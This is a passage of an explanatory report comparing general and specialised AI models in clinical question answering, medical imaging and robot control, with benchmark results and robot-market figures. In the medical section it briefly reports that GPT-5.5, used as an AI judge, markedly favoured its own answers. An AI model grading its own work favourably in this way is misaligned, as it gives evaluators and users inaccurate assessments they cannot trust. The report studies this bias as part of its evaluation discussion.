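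The general models may already have been trained on most of what the medical training added. Many of the medical models were trained on PubMed, a public database of biomedical papers, and nobody outside the companies knows how much of it was already in the base models' training data. Later tests have mostly given similar results. *BRIDGE* (2025) ranked 95 models on real clinical text and found no general advantage for medical ones. The best of these, Google's MedGemma-27B, came 14th. *HIVMedQA* (2025) found the same on questions about HIV, again with MedGemma as the exception.

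The newest medical models do better. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models on 30 sets of medical tasks, and the recent medical models beat the models they were built on in nearly all of them. One with 32 billion parameters also beat much larger general models. So medical training can still help, at least when it starts from a good recent model. But the strongest general models stayed ahead, and the best medical model, Baichuan M3, came eighth on tasks that a program can check and third on open-ended ones.

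In text, specialised models have most clearly outperformed general ones on small, repetitive jobs. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) found that models with only 345 million parameters, trained on clinical notes and then on the task, easily beat much larger general models that were given only a prompt. *Large Language Models in the Clinic* (2024) reported that GPT-4 scored 71.3 out of 100 at picking out disease names in biomedical text, on a measure that penalises both missed names and false ones, while the best specialised system had reached 90. Both results are old, and newer general models may have closed the gap. But a hospital with millions of notes to process might still choose a small specialised model because it costs less to run.

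### General models against clinical tools

Doctors rarely use bare models like these. Many use OpenEvidence, a service that uses a language model to answer clinical questions and cites the medical literature. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports the company's estimate that 40% of physicians use it.

In June 2026, Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, published a study in *Nature Medicine* comparing general models with two clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. The general models outperformed the clinical tools throughout. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* gives the scores. On licensing exam questions, Google's Gemini led with 97.4%, against 89.6% for OpenEvidence and 88.4% for UpToDate. On HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations, OpenAI's GPT scored 88.0%, and the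 two clinical tools scored 62.6% and 61.3%.

The exam questions are public, and peer reviewers of the study objected that the general models had probably trained on the answers. HealthBench is OpenAI's own benchmark, and AI models graded the answers. The most useful part of the study is therefore the test that the researchers added in response to the reviewers, in which 12 doctors graded answers to 100 questions that physicians had asked. The general models also did better on this test.

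Within weeks, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse. Doctors compared two answers side by side without knowing which system had produced each, and judged only answers to questions in their own specialty.

| | NYU Langone study | Survey run by OpenEvidence |
|---|---|---|
| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
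| Real questions from doctors | 100, asked in a workplace version of ChatGPT | 620, asked on OpenEvidence |
| Doctors who graded | 12, at one institution | 149, in 36 US states |
| Method | Scored each answer alone | Chose between two answers |
| Winner | General models | OpenEvidence |

The main measure was the share of comparisons a system won minus the share it lost. On accuracy, doctors preferred OpenEvidence in 45.0% of its comparisons with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 in 14.7%, with the rest tied, so OpenEvidence was 30.3 points ahead. Averaged over its three rivals, OpenEvidence was 24.7 points ahead on accuracy and 38.8 points ahead on the quality of its sources. Claude and Gemini were roughly even on accuracy, and GPT-5.5 was 21.1 points behind.

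OpenEvidence ran the survey and paid the doctors who took part. The researchers have no ties to the company, fixed their analysis in advance and published the questions and ratings. But only 149 of the 12,000 physicians the company emailed finished the survey, and about half of those were registered users of its product. Registered users gave OpenEvidence a lead of 33.8 points on accuracy, compared with 22.6 among the others. Answer length also mattered. GPT-5.5 usually gave the shorter answer, but it was not behind on accuracy in the few comparisons where its answer was longer. OpenEvidence, however, led even when its own answers were shorter.

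The prompting was also unequal, though perhaps realistically so. OpenEvidence's makers had tuned it for this kind of question, while the general models received the question, web search and few instructions. The result shows what a doctor would ordinarily get from each system, but a hospital that wrote careful prompts might get better answers from the general models.

Feng and her co-authors suggest that the two studies differ partly because each took its questions from the users of one kind of tool. Doctors may bring different problems to ChatGPT than to OpenEvidence, and each kind of system won on questions from its own users. That can't be the whole explanation, because the studies also disagreed on HealthBench questions, which both used. There, the doctors in Feng's study put OpenEvidence 14.1 points ahead on accuracy, whereas the AI judges in the NYU study had put it far behind. When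 Feng's team had AI models repeat the doctors' evaluations, the models usually agreed with the doctors about the best system but ranked the others differently, and GPT-5.5 markedly favoured its own answers.

OpenEvidence has accused the NYU team of hiding a conflict of interest. The company says the team had asked for access to its system to build a rival product, and that the paper appeared after the company refused. Oermann told Spichak that he and his colleagues had disclosed their interests as the journal requires.

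Smaller studies have had mixed results. In *AI-enabled clinical decision support in breast cancer care*, graders at several hospitals rated OpenAI's ChatGPT-5 Thinking above both OpenEvidence and Prof. Valmed, a tool certified in Europe as a medical device. In *Battle of the Bots*, a test of 15 AI tools on 126 questions about bone and joint infections, OpenEvidence tied for first with Microsoft Copilot, a general assistant. On present evidence, neither kind of system is reliably better at answering doctors' questions, and the rankings may change with the next update.

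### Medical images

General models that can pass written medical exams have been much weaker at reading scans. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) tested five of them on 50 difficult cases from several kinds of scan. Experienced radiologists correctly diagnosed 83% of the cases, trainees 45%, and GPT-5, the best of the models, 30%. Newer models may do better.

That test compared general models with people and would have been a poor test of specialised software. A program that detects only collapsed lungs could answer hardly any of the 50 cases, though it might be excellent at its one job. A fair comparison would give both kinds of system the same new X-rays and ask about one condition.

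Accuracy alone can mislead. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have a collapsed lung. The narrow detector finds 19 of them and raises 30 false alarms, while the general model finds 15 and raises 10. The general model is more accurate, at 98.5% against 96.9%, but most emergency departments would choose the detector because it misses one collapsed lung rather than five.

*Multi Anatomy X-Ray Foundation Model* (2025) tests narrowness more directly, though not with a frontier model. It compares a model trained on X-rays of many body parts with one trained only on chest X-rays, both from scratch. Models that specialised in chests were better at detecting chest disease and outlining structures in the image. This may be a case of negative transfer, or the chest model may have spent more of its training on chests. The broad model can also read X-rays of other body parts, which a hospital might value more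 than a small gain on chest X-rays.

In radiology, "generalist" often means a system that handles several kinds of scan, which is still narrow compared with GPT-5. According to *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a commercial model that drafts radiologists' reports, most work in the field still concerns chest X-rays or a single type of image.

In tests of medical models, the answers can leak through radiologists' reports. Researchers often use software to extract the correct answers for X-rays from these reports. Shahid and Iqbal (2026), in *Prospective Clinical Indication, Post-Hoc Report Leakage, and Fusion Design*, point out that a model given text from the same report can find the answer there without using the image. The only text that belongs in a fair test is the doctor's reason for ordering the scan, because the rest is written after someone has read the image.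 The leak favours general models, because a narrow detector that takes only images cannot use the report.

Some engineers prefer to combine specialised models rather than replace them. The system in *Picking the Right Specialist* (2026) chooses from a pool of chest X-ray models for each request: 17 that diagnose disease, 19 that write reports, 13 that answer questions and 6 that mark where a finding is. This is a form of convergence in which specialised models are assembled into one system, and it works much like Bundy's Big Switch. The approach suits radiology fairly well, since detecting a collapsed lung and writing the report are separate steps, and a radiologist can check each one.

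### From answers to patients

Doctors who have both kinds of tool may use both. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at a research and education centre, told Spichak that he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but uses a general model for difficult cases. If many doctors do the same, both kinds of product can sell well even if one does better in tests.

None of these comparisons measured whether patients got better. Exam questions supply the relevant facts, but a doctor has to work out which facts matter and get them from a patient who may forget to mention a drug. Doctors' ratings of answers may not reflect the effect on patients either, because a slightly lower-rated answer might not change treatment, while a well-written one could contain a wrong dose that kills someone. The MIT researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi told Spichak that there isn't enough evidence that any of these systems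 improves patients' outcomes. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning clinics to a general model, a clinical tool or neither, then counting missed diagnoses and complications.

The results for text also provide no evidence about machines that touch patients. A model may be able to describe every step of removing a gallbladder, but a surgical robot has to grip the tissue without tearing it and stop when the bleeding starts. Written exams don't test these skills, and experiments with robots are needed to find out whether one model can learn them and use them in different machines.

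## Tests of one model across many robot bodies

Robot tests are laborious because someone has to reset the objects after every attempt, but several groups have trained one robot policy for many jobs or many bodies and compared it with policies trained for a single job. These experiments give some evidence about whether robots' models will converge, but almost none about whether their bodies will.

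### From pictures to movements

Physical Intelligence, an American start-up, wants one model to control any robot in any task. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe its newest named model, a vision-language-action model with about 5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. When somebody asks a robot to peel vegetables, it works roughly like this:

1. The robot sends the model the instruction, the positions of its joints and images from up to four cameras.
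2. The model turns each piece of an image, each word and the joint positions into lists of numbers.
3. A general model of images and text, Google's Gemma 3, processes all the lists together and updates each one in light of the others. The numbers for the word "peeler" can then reflect where the peeler lies in the picture. This is the shared representation.
4. A smaller network, the "action expert", uses that representation to produce the next 50 commands for the joints. Most of the company's robots take 50 commands a second, so this is one second of movement.
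5. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands and then switches to a newer plan, based on newer images.

Some models output movements as tokens, the units of text that a language model writes. If a joint can turn through 360 degrees and engineers divide that range into 256 steps of about 1.4 degrees, the model picks a step the way it would pick a word. This method is simple but can be slow. At 50 commands per second, with 14 numbers per command, one second of movement for two arms would take 700 tokens unless engineers compress them.

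The alternative is a smooth trajectory, which π0.7's action expert produces by a method called flow matching. It avoids a problem with averages. Suppose a cup stands in the way, and half the people who recorded demonstrations steered the gripper 10 cm to the left of it while the others steered 10 cm to the right. A network that learned the average would drive straight into the cup. In flow matching, the plan starts as random numbers, and the network pushes it towards something a demonstrator might have done:

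A ← A + v(A, o, t)/5

Here *A* is the plan, *o* is what the robot senses and has been told, *t* is how far the process has got, and *v* is the push. π0.7 takes five such steps. In an idealised version of the cup example, a plan that starts 3 cm to the right gets a push of 7, so it moves to 4.4, 5.8, 7.2, 8.6 and finally 10 cm. A plan that starts on the left ends 10 cm to the left, and both plans miss the cup.

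### A common format for different joints

Robots have different numbers of joints, so a command for one can be meaningless for another. Engineers can avoid this problem by having the model output where the hand should go. Each robot's own software then uses geometry to calculate the joint angles, so a humanoid and an arm bolted to a table can follow the same command.

They can also use a fixed-length list of numbers, long enough for the largest robot. Two arms with six joints and a gripper each need 14 numbers, and a one-armed robot uses only seven of them. Fingers make the list longer. *DexJoCo* (2026), a simulated benchmark for robot hands, uses 22 numbers for one arm with its hand and 44 for two.

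π0.7 can work with joint angles or hand positions, and a word in its prompt tells it which to use. Hand positions might seem the better choice for moving a skill between bodies, but Physical Intelligence's earlier models gained nothing noticeable from them, so the company ran its transfer tests with joint angles.

Even with a common format, different robot bodies can need different movements for the same task. To put a shirt in a bag, a short robot has to hold the bag open with one arm and fill it with the other, while a taller one can drop the shirt in from above with a single arm. The model has to learn which strategy suits the body it is controlling.

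### Gato and Open X-Embodiment

DeepMind's Gato, from 2022, was an early attempt at a very broad model. It turned all its data into tokens, and one network with one set of weights played Atari games, captioned images, chatted and stacked blocks with a real robot arm. It learned the games largely by copying specialist programs, and it performed well below them on many tasks. Gato made it plausible that one network could hold such different skills, though most of those skills did not involve robots.

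A year later, a large group of laboratories pooled their robot recordings as Open X-Embodiment. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) puts the pool at more than a million recordings from 22 bodies. The laboratories then compared a policy trained on the pool with the policies each had developed for its own robot. Where a laboratory had little data, the pooled policy, a small network, succeeded about 50% more often on average. Where a laboratory had a lot, the same network did no better than one trained on that laboratory's data alone, and only a much larger network gained from the pool. This fits the earlier example of jars and bottles.

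### Toyota's blind comparison

*A Careful Examination*, from the Toyota Research Institute, tested broad training more strictly than most robot studies do. The researchers trained a general policy on about 1,700 hours of recordings, drawn from more than 500 of their own tasks and from other laboratories' public data. For each test task, they compared a fine-tuned copy of the general policy with a policy of the same design trained from scratch on that task alone. On familiar tasks, they also tested the general policy without fine-tuning.

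The researchers ran about 1,800 trials on real robots, 50 for each combination of task, policy and condition. The order was random, and the tester didn't know which policy was in control. The tester matched the objects on the table to a picture laid over the camera's view so that every policy had the same start. The researchers tried to choose tasks that a policy would complete about half the time, so the differences between policies are more informative than the success rates.

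Across all tasks combined, the fine-tuned generalist beat the single-task policies, both in simulation and on real robots. Many individual comparisons were too close to be conclusive. With 50 trials and a 50% success rate, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. The table shows the number of tasks on which the fine-tuned generalist succeeded clearly more often.

| Tasks and conditions | Real robots | Simulation |
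|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks, usual conditions | 2 of 3 | 3 of 16 |
| Familiar tasks, changed conditions | 2 of 5 | 10 of 16 |
| New, complex tasks, usual conditions | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The advantage in simulation grew when conditions changed, which matters when moving a robot to another site. The difference in data requirements was even larger. For setting a breakfast table, the general policy needed only 15% of the recordings to outperform a single-task policy trained on all of them, and the single-task policy never finished the job. On the complex simulated tasks, the general policy needed less than 30% of the data. In the cost formula, needing less data lowers *a*, the cost of adapting a general model to one more task.

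Without fine-tuning, the generalist had no such advantage. In eight comparisons on real robots, it was worse than the single-task policy three times and indistinguishable from it five times. After the tests, the team found an error in how it had scaled the training data, which may have contributed to these results.

Fine-tuning can also go wrong. In the simulated task of turning a cup upside down, the fine-tuned policy succeeded only a third of the time, far less often than the other two policies. In 89 of its 200 attempts, the robot never moved from its starting position.

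The researchers also repeated the broad training without the other laboratories' recordings. The recordings helped when the team had limited data for the task, even though many came from different robots. With plenty of task data, a narrower general policy might do just as well.

### Skills carried from one body to another

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a single model that controls three robots: ALOHA (two light arms), a pair of Franka arms, and Apollo (a humanoid). In some of its 230 benchmark tasks, a robot had to do something for which Google had collected training data only on another robot. Models trained on a single robot's data did poorly on these tasks, while the shared model did much better and completed some of them.

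The benefit depended on how much data each robot already had. ALOHA had a lot, and adding other robots' recordings alone helped it little. It gained more once Google used Motion Transfer, a training method that aligns the movements of different bodies. The humanoid had the least data and gained the most from the added recordings, but Motion Transfer helped it less, perhaps because its body differs so much from the others.

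Google's complete system also combines two models. One plans the task and sends each step to the other, which moves the robot. When asked to pack a suitcase for London, the planning model looks up the weather forecast and sends an instruction to pack the rain jacket.

Physical Intelligence tested whether π0.7 could fold T-shirts on a pair of UR5e arms. The company had collected folding data on light arms but none on the UR5e arms, which are longer, much heavier and mounted differently. π0.7 succeeded 80% of the time, with some help from a second model that draws what the scene should look like a few seconds later. Ten of the company's most experienced operators, with an average of 375 hours of remote control, succeeded 80.6% of the time when they first tried the task on the UR5e arms. Operators of the light arms often tilted the gripper to pick up the cloth, but π0.7 gripped it from straight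 above, which suited the heavier arms.

This is good evidence that a fairly delicate skill can transfer between arms of different sizes. However, all the robots in these experiments were arms with two-fingered grippers, some on wheeled bases, so their bodies varied less than the "any" in the company's ambition implies.

Ai and colleagues also compared π0.7 with specialist models that the company had trained separately to make espresso, build boxes and fold laundry. The general model was about as reliable, and it was faster with boxes and difficult laundry. But π0.7 had learned partly from recordings of those specialists at work, so even if a customer eventually needs only one model, the company had to train the specialists first. When the company left recordings of robots running on their own out of the training data, the general model did significantly worse on all of these tasks.

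π0.7 often succeeded more than 90% of the time on tasks it had practised, compared with 60–80% on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot. A job made up of three new tasks, each with a 70% chance of success, would succeed about a third of the time.

It is also hard to know which tasks are new to a model. π0.7 loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer while a person talked it through the steps. Physical Intelligence had found only two episodes of a robot closing an air fryer in its own data, along with some recordings from a public dataset. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* points out that in the public recordings, an arm opens an air fryer's drawer and puts a bottle inside, which is very close to the supposedly new task. Tests of medical models have the same problem when they use old exam questions, which the models may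 have seen in training.

In a more convincing experiment, leaving out the 20% of recordings with the most varied tasks hurt performance on unfamiliar tasks much more than leaving out a random 20%. Variety therefore seems to help independently of the amount of data.

Since October 2026, other companies have been able to apply to fine-tune these models through an online service. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) presents some early users, including Almond, whose two-armed robot smooths parts for its own assembly after four days of work with the service. Physical Intelligence sells the service and chose these examples, so they are better evidence of the models' range than of their reliability. They do show convergence in model in practice, with many companies running fine-tuned versions of one model in their own machines.

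### Specialists trained by trial and error

The hardest policies for these models to match are those trained by reinforcement learning. The robot attempts a task, receives a reward when it succeeds and adjusts its policy to make rewarded movements more likely. A person often steps in to correct it. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) reported nearly perfect success on tasks such as precision assembly after 1 to 2.5 hours of training on a real robot. On average, their policies succeeded twice as often as those from earlier methods and worked 1.8 times as fast.

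*Res-HIL* (2026) shortens training further by starting from a policy that imitates people and learning only corrections to it. After ten minutes of training, the policy put a peg in an easy hole every time and succeeded on a cable task 92% of the time. Its successful attempts took 5.46 seconds on average, compared with 5.83 seconds for a policy trained only to imitate 100 demonstrations. In the same tests, the 2024 method of Luo and colleagues didn't solve either cable task, so near-perfect results on one set of parts may not carry over to another. *RL-100* (2025) trained policies for eight real tasks and reports that they succeeded more often than human operators and finished sooner.

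No general model in these studies was tested on the same cable and peg tasks, so a direct ranking is impossible. Simulated tests of robot hands do show how far general models fall short. In *HandsOn* (2026), the best of eight models trained on many tasks succeeded 29.1% of the time over 50 tasks. Choosing the best model for each task would raise that only to 35.4%. In *DexJoCo*, Physical Intelligence's earlier π0.5 had the best overall result across 11 tasks, but a far smaller network trained from scratch performed comparably.

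Throughput, the number of successes in a given time, also matters in a factory. Suppose one robot takes 20 seconds per attempt and succeeds 95% of the time, and another takes 10 seconds and succeeds 85% of the time. In ten minutes, the slower robot completes about 28 parts and the faster one 51, but the faster one fails nine times and the slower one only once or twice. If each failure stops the line for two minutes, the faster robot completes about 18 parts in ten minutes and the slower one about 22.

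The distinction between general and specialist models is partly artificial, because a specialist can be built from a general model. *RL Token* (2026) attaches a small network to Physical Intelligence's π0.6 and trains it on the most delicate part of a single task for 400 to 1,000 attempts. The small network can react 50 times a second, which the large model can't. On an Ethernet cable task that π0.6 already did well, the robot got faster and its success rate held steady.

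### Cars and robot arms

Training one model on both a robot arm and a car is a harder test of convergence than training it on two pairs of arms, because an arm and a car have much less in common. A car uses a steering wheel and pedals and should move through traffic without hitting anything, while an arm has to touch objects to do its work.

*MiMo-Embodied* (2025), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes the most direct attempt, an open model trained on both driving and robotics. It reports that the model set records on 17 robotics benchmarks, did very well on 12 driving benchmarks, and outperformed specialised models in both fields. The model's makers conclude that the two kinds of training strongly helped each other.

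The robotics benchmarks behind this result cover planning a task, understanding space and finding the part of an object that a robot could grasp or press. A model can mark the handle of a mug in a photograph and still be unable to lift the mug, so the result supports sharing only the part of a model that perceives and plans. Sharing that part is plausible anyway, since judging the distance to a ball is much the same problem in a street and in a kitchen. The result doesn't show whether learning steering commands and learning finger movements help each other.

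Researchers could answer this question by training one model on driving, one on manipulation and one on both, with the same design and enough computing power for each, and then running all three on a real car and a real arm. Tesla plans to use one model for its cars and its humanoid robot, which could provide such a comparison if the company published the results.

Some machines lie between the two cases. Actor, another early partner of Physical Intelligence, runs a wheel loader in Utah that scoops up material and loads it into a dump truck with nobody on board. The loader has to position a heavy vehicle and also handle what it picks up. Physical Intelligence began with arms that fold laundry and now supplies models for the loader, though fine-tuning for this work may have replaced much of what the model had learned about folding laundry.

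### A language model with a paintbrush

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 as a general model for computer work, but people soon connected it to robots. Thijs Simonian, an OpenAI employee, gave it a cheap arm, some brushes and a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. According to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, it painted the bridge very well after five iterations. Others posted videos of it slicing cucumbers and driving a car around a parking lot.

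虎嗅网's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) describes how Astra chose where to start the painting and checked its progress through a camera, rather than replaying a stored path. Astra specified where the tip of the arm should go, and ordinary software worked out the joint angles. Earlier language models had mostly planned the steps and left the movements to a separate robot model.

In a small test with the same kind of arm, which costs about $150, Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. With so few attempts, the true success rate for the block could be anywhere from about 75% to nearly 100%, but the gap between the two tasks is far too large to be chance. The block can be a centimetre off and still land in the bowl, while fitting the puzzle piece requires precise contact and control of force.

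Astra was also slow. It paused for seconds between movements, and when someone let it control a four-legged robot directly at 50 commands a second, the robot ran for only five seconds. Understanding Robots found that researchers disagreed about what this approach could achieve. Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich thought one large model might eventually do both the reasoning and the movement. Zeyu Shen of Princeton doubted that Astra would take over, because it reacts too slowly to sudden changes and is too large to run on board a robot.

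Some of the slowness comes from the software around the model. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* reports an experiment in which Astra had to stand three bottles upright with real arms. With its original controls, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, took a median of 16.6 minutes and used $164.34 of computing per attempt. New controls let it send several commands without waiting for another answer from the model. It then succeeded every time, in 4 minutes and at a cost of $12.72. The model itself was unchanged, but few customers would pay that much for this task.

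By November, newer versions were controlling a simulated humanoid in a test by the firm Artificial Analysis. The models wrote code to direct the robot, and a separate controller kept it balanced. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 61 of 100 attempts at ten household and industrial tasks. All nine models walked the robot around a warehouse without disturbing the packages, but none got any laundry into the washing machine. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, they placed a total of five dishes. Whenever a model got a box onto a shelf, the robot squeezed it between its palms instead of gripping it with its fingers.

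These results weaken the claim that a model needs robot data to control a robot at all. Broad training on text, images and code seems to help a model with deciding what to do and where to move, but much less with touching things, which remains the difficult part.

### The shortage of robot data

In *How to Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, Goldberg puts the gap between robot data and the data used to train models of images and text at 100,000 years. He gets the figure by converting the words and images used to train a large model into time. For example, a person reading 240 words a minute without stopping would need about 7,900 years to read a trillion words. The figure therefore measures how much data language models consume, not robot experience, and robots may need much less data or a different kind.

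Robot datasets are small. Toyota's 1,700-hour dataset is about ten weeks long. Collecting an hour of data by steering a robot remotely takes at least an hour of a person's work. Collecting data with hand-held grippers is cheaper because it needs no robot, and filming people doing chores is cheaper still, but video doesn't record how hard a hand squeezes.

In *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, Goldberg (2025) recommends "good old fashioned engineering", in which companies use conventional methods to build robots that are useful now, sell them and collect data while the robots work. Ambi Robotics, where he also works, has gathered 200,000 hours of data, or about 23 years' worth, from machines that have sorted 100 million packages. Because customers pay for the robots, the data cost the company almost nothing.

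Parcel machines collect data about parcels, which limits their usefulness to generalists. Goldberg claims only that these machines close the gap for a practical subclass of skills. If most working robots are specialists, their owners will accumulate far more data for specialised models than for general ones, unless the owners agree to pool it.

### What simulation can replace

A simulator can run thousands of robots at once without damaging anything real. During the development of *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, Google ran more than 90% of its test episodes in simulation. After matching the look and physics of the simulated scenes to the real ones, it found that models ranked in much the same order in both. NVIDIA reports a similar agreement between its simulated benchmark and a real-world one.

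If simulation ranks models in the same order as real-world tests, that is enough for choosing which model to develop further, but a buyer also needs to know how often a model will succeed. If two models succeed 60% and 40% of the time in simulation but 30% and 20% in a real kitchen, simulation ranks them correctly, yet neither is fit for sale. Simulation can also underestimate success rates, as it did in two of Toyota's tasks, in one case probably because the simulator ended attempts too early.

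The physics of contact is the hardest part to simulate. Cloth folds in countless ways, and a small error in simulated friction can determine whether a cup slips. *RoboDojo*, the benchmark on which Fable 5.2 did well in simulation, also includes real robots because simulation misses problems that appear when robots are put to use.

### From fifty trials to years of service

Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, warn that a task that looks solved in a demonstration may still be brittle in use. One reason is that even rare failures add up over many attempts. A robot that attempts a task every 30 seconds for 16 hours a day makes 1,920 attempts. With a 99% success rate, which would be an excellent score on any benchmark here, it fails about 19 times a day.

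Short tests can't even establish that rate. If a robot fails with probability *p*, its chance of completing *n* independent attempts without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when *n* is about 3/p. A robot that succeeds in all 50 trials of a test could therefore still have a failure rate of up to about 6%, or 115 failures a day. To be reasonably sure that a robot fails less than once in 10,000 attempts, a tester would need about 30,000 attempts without a failure. That is far more than in any real-world test described here, though the robot in the example would make that many attempts in 16 days of work.

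Even 30,000 attempts cover only the conditions of those 16 days. Over several years, gears wear, cameras shift on their mounts and suppliers change their packaging. Some early users of Physical Intelligence's service also had trouble with their network connections, which matter a lot when the model runs in a distant data centre.

Laboratory trials also start from a prepared scene, and a person resets it afterwards. In service, nobody resets the scene, so a shirt that the robot drops behind the washing machine is still there an hour later.

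## What robots do in factories, warehouses and homes

Factories avoid many of these problems by arranging the workspace for the robot. A clamp or conveyor puts each part in the same place, so the robot can repeat one movement for years. Factories use millions of robots this way, while humanoids that do regular work are still rare.

### How many robots there are

Factories had a record 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, more than twice as many as seven years earlier, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). IFR, the International Federation of Robotics, has compiled robot statistics for three decades but began counting humanoids only in 2026. Together with IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), the release gives these figures for one year:

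| Kind of robot | Units worldwide in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Consumer robots, mostly for the home | 34.2 million sold |
| Industrial robots | over 600,000 installed |
| Professional service robots, for jobs such as transport and cleaning | almost 250,000 sold |
| Full-size humanoids for professional use | about 7,000 sold |

The figures for service robots come from a sample of 238 suppliers, so the true totals are probably higher.

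On these numbers, factories installed about 86 industrial robots for every humanoid sold. IFR's humanoid count is lower than other counts, partly because it includes only robots taller than 140 cm and excludes those for consumers and armed forces. For 2025, the research firm Omdia counted roughly 13,000 humanoids of all sizes (Ngo, 2026), Counterpoint Research counted 16,000 (Robotics and Automation News, 2026), and IDC counted more than 18,000 (IDC, 2026). Even with IDC's figure, there were 33 new industrial robots for each humanoid.

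Estimates of humanoid robot shipments for the first half of 2026 differ even more. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) gives a worldwide total of 19,100, from the research firm Smart Analytics Global. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) puts it above 22,000. But 廖's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026) reports a claim by the head of a Chinese industry group that China alone shipped more than 40,000. The group did not disclose how it counted. Either Counterpoint missed almost half of all shipments, or the group included machines that Counterpoint would leave out.

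Even the figures for a single company vary. Unitree, one of the two largest makers, built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and booked sales of 5,215, according to its listing prospectus. Omdia had estimated Unitree's shipments at 4,200, and those of Tesla, Figure and Agility, the best-known American makers, at between 150 and 500 each (CGTN, 2026).

By any of these counts, humanoids make up at most a few percent of new robots, so the market has not converged. But their numbers are growing much faster than those of industrial robots. Counterpoint's total for the half-year was nearly four times that of a year earlier, while installations of industrial robots rose by 11% in 2025.

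Not all of the 5 million industrial robots have specialised bodies, however. IFR (2026) uses an international standard that defines an industrial robot as a "reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator". As Berkowitz noted, one arm can do different jobs with different hands. Factories had therefore adopted a fairly general body long before humanoids arrived, and it looks nothing like a person. Most of the specialisation is in the tool, the program and the equipment around the arm.

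### What people do with humanoids

Most humanoid robots don't go to factories or warehouses. Xataka's *Los envíos de robots humanoides se han triplicado* (2026) gives Counterpoint's breakdown of shipments for the first half of 2026: 33.6% went to entertainment and performances, 27% to data production and research, and 19% to service and guidance, such as helping visitors find their way. Manufacturing received 12.8% and logistics 4.9%, about 3,900 robots in total. By comparison, factories install about 300,000 industrial robots in six months at the 2025 rate.

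Smart Analytics Global found almost the opposite, with more than 70% of shipments going to "industrial and commercial" uses. The firms may disagree because they define "commercial" differently. AgiBot, the largest maker, sells small robots that are popular with Chinese companies renting them out for shows, and a robot rented to dance could count as either commercial or entertainment. IDC's figures for 2025 are closer to Counterpoint's, with more than 85% of humanoids used for performances, education, data collection and guided tours.

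A company that buys a humanoid to record training data is betting that such robots will be useful later. Its purchase counts as a shipment now, even though the robot has not taken over another machine's work. Susanne Bieller, IFR's secretary general, said that many of the 7,000 full-size humanoids also went to research institutions or companies collecting data (Sterling, 2026, *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year*). Some of the demand also comes from governments. Morgan Stanley found that state-owned enterprises placed many of China's orders in 2025, for places such as power plants and data centres as well as for entertainment (Fortune, 2026).

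IFR says that most current uses of humanoids are specialised and often need a person to operate the robot remotely. Although these robots have general-purpose bodies, their work is as narrow as a parcel sorter's.

The model that controls a robot may be specialized too. Galbot, a Chinese company whose robots work in unstaffed pharmacies, has developed vision-language-action models specifically for industrial work. A factory that used only Galbot's robots could have machines with similar bodies that still ran specialized models.

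### A contest over parcels

Edwards (2026), in *Humanoids won't scale on factory floors until costs drop*, says that the best humanoid demonstrations in parcel handling reach around 1,000 picks an hour in controlled conditions, while specialised machines reach between 1,300 and nearly 3,000. At those speeds, a warehouse would need up to three humanoids to replace one specialised machine. If it needed three, each could cost only a third as much to run for the total running cost to be the same. Edwards gives no source for these speeds, and he is a co-founder of Plus One Robotics, which sells automation for parcel handling.

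A trial at China's postal service suggests that the gap may be narrowing. Chip.pl describes 45 Robotera humanoids at a logistics centre in Hangzhou, which have arms and heads but a fixed or wheeled base instead of legs. Tests began in April 2026, and speeds rose from about 500 or 600 parcels an hour to 1,200, or 1,500 in some accounts. That would match the slower specialised machines in Edwards's comparison.

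Robotera also claims an operational effectiveness above 90%, but it is unclear what this means. Chip.pl found no consistent method of measurement, no figures for a full shift and no record of how often workers stepped in. The number of robots in each test is also unclear, so the speeds may not be comparable with Edwards's.

The missing error rate could decide whether such a robot is worth buying. If it attempts 1,200 parcels an hour and handles 90% correctly, it fails 120 times. A worker who needs ten seconds to correct each failure would spend 20 minutes of every hour on one robot. Edwards thinks one person could eventually supervise 50 or more robots. At this speed, 50 robots would attempt 60,000 parcels an hour and one worker could correct only 360 failures, so the robots would have to succeed at least 99.4% of the time.

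The Hangzhou robots pick up small parcels, identify them, turn them the right way and place them where the automatic sorter can take them in. They also remove oddly shaped parcels that might jam it. People used to do this work between the machines, so the humanoids replace people and leave the specialised sorter in place. In Mason's kitchen, similarly, a robot does the cooking and nobody plans to get rid of the dishwasher.

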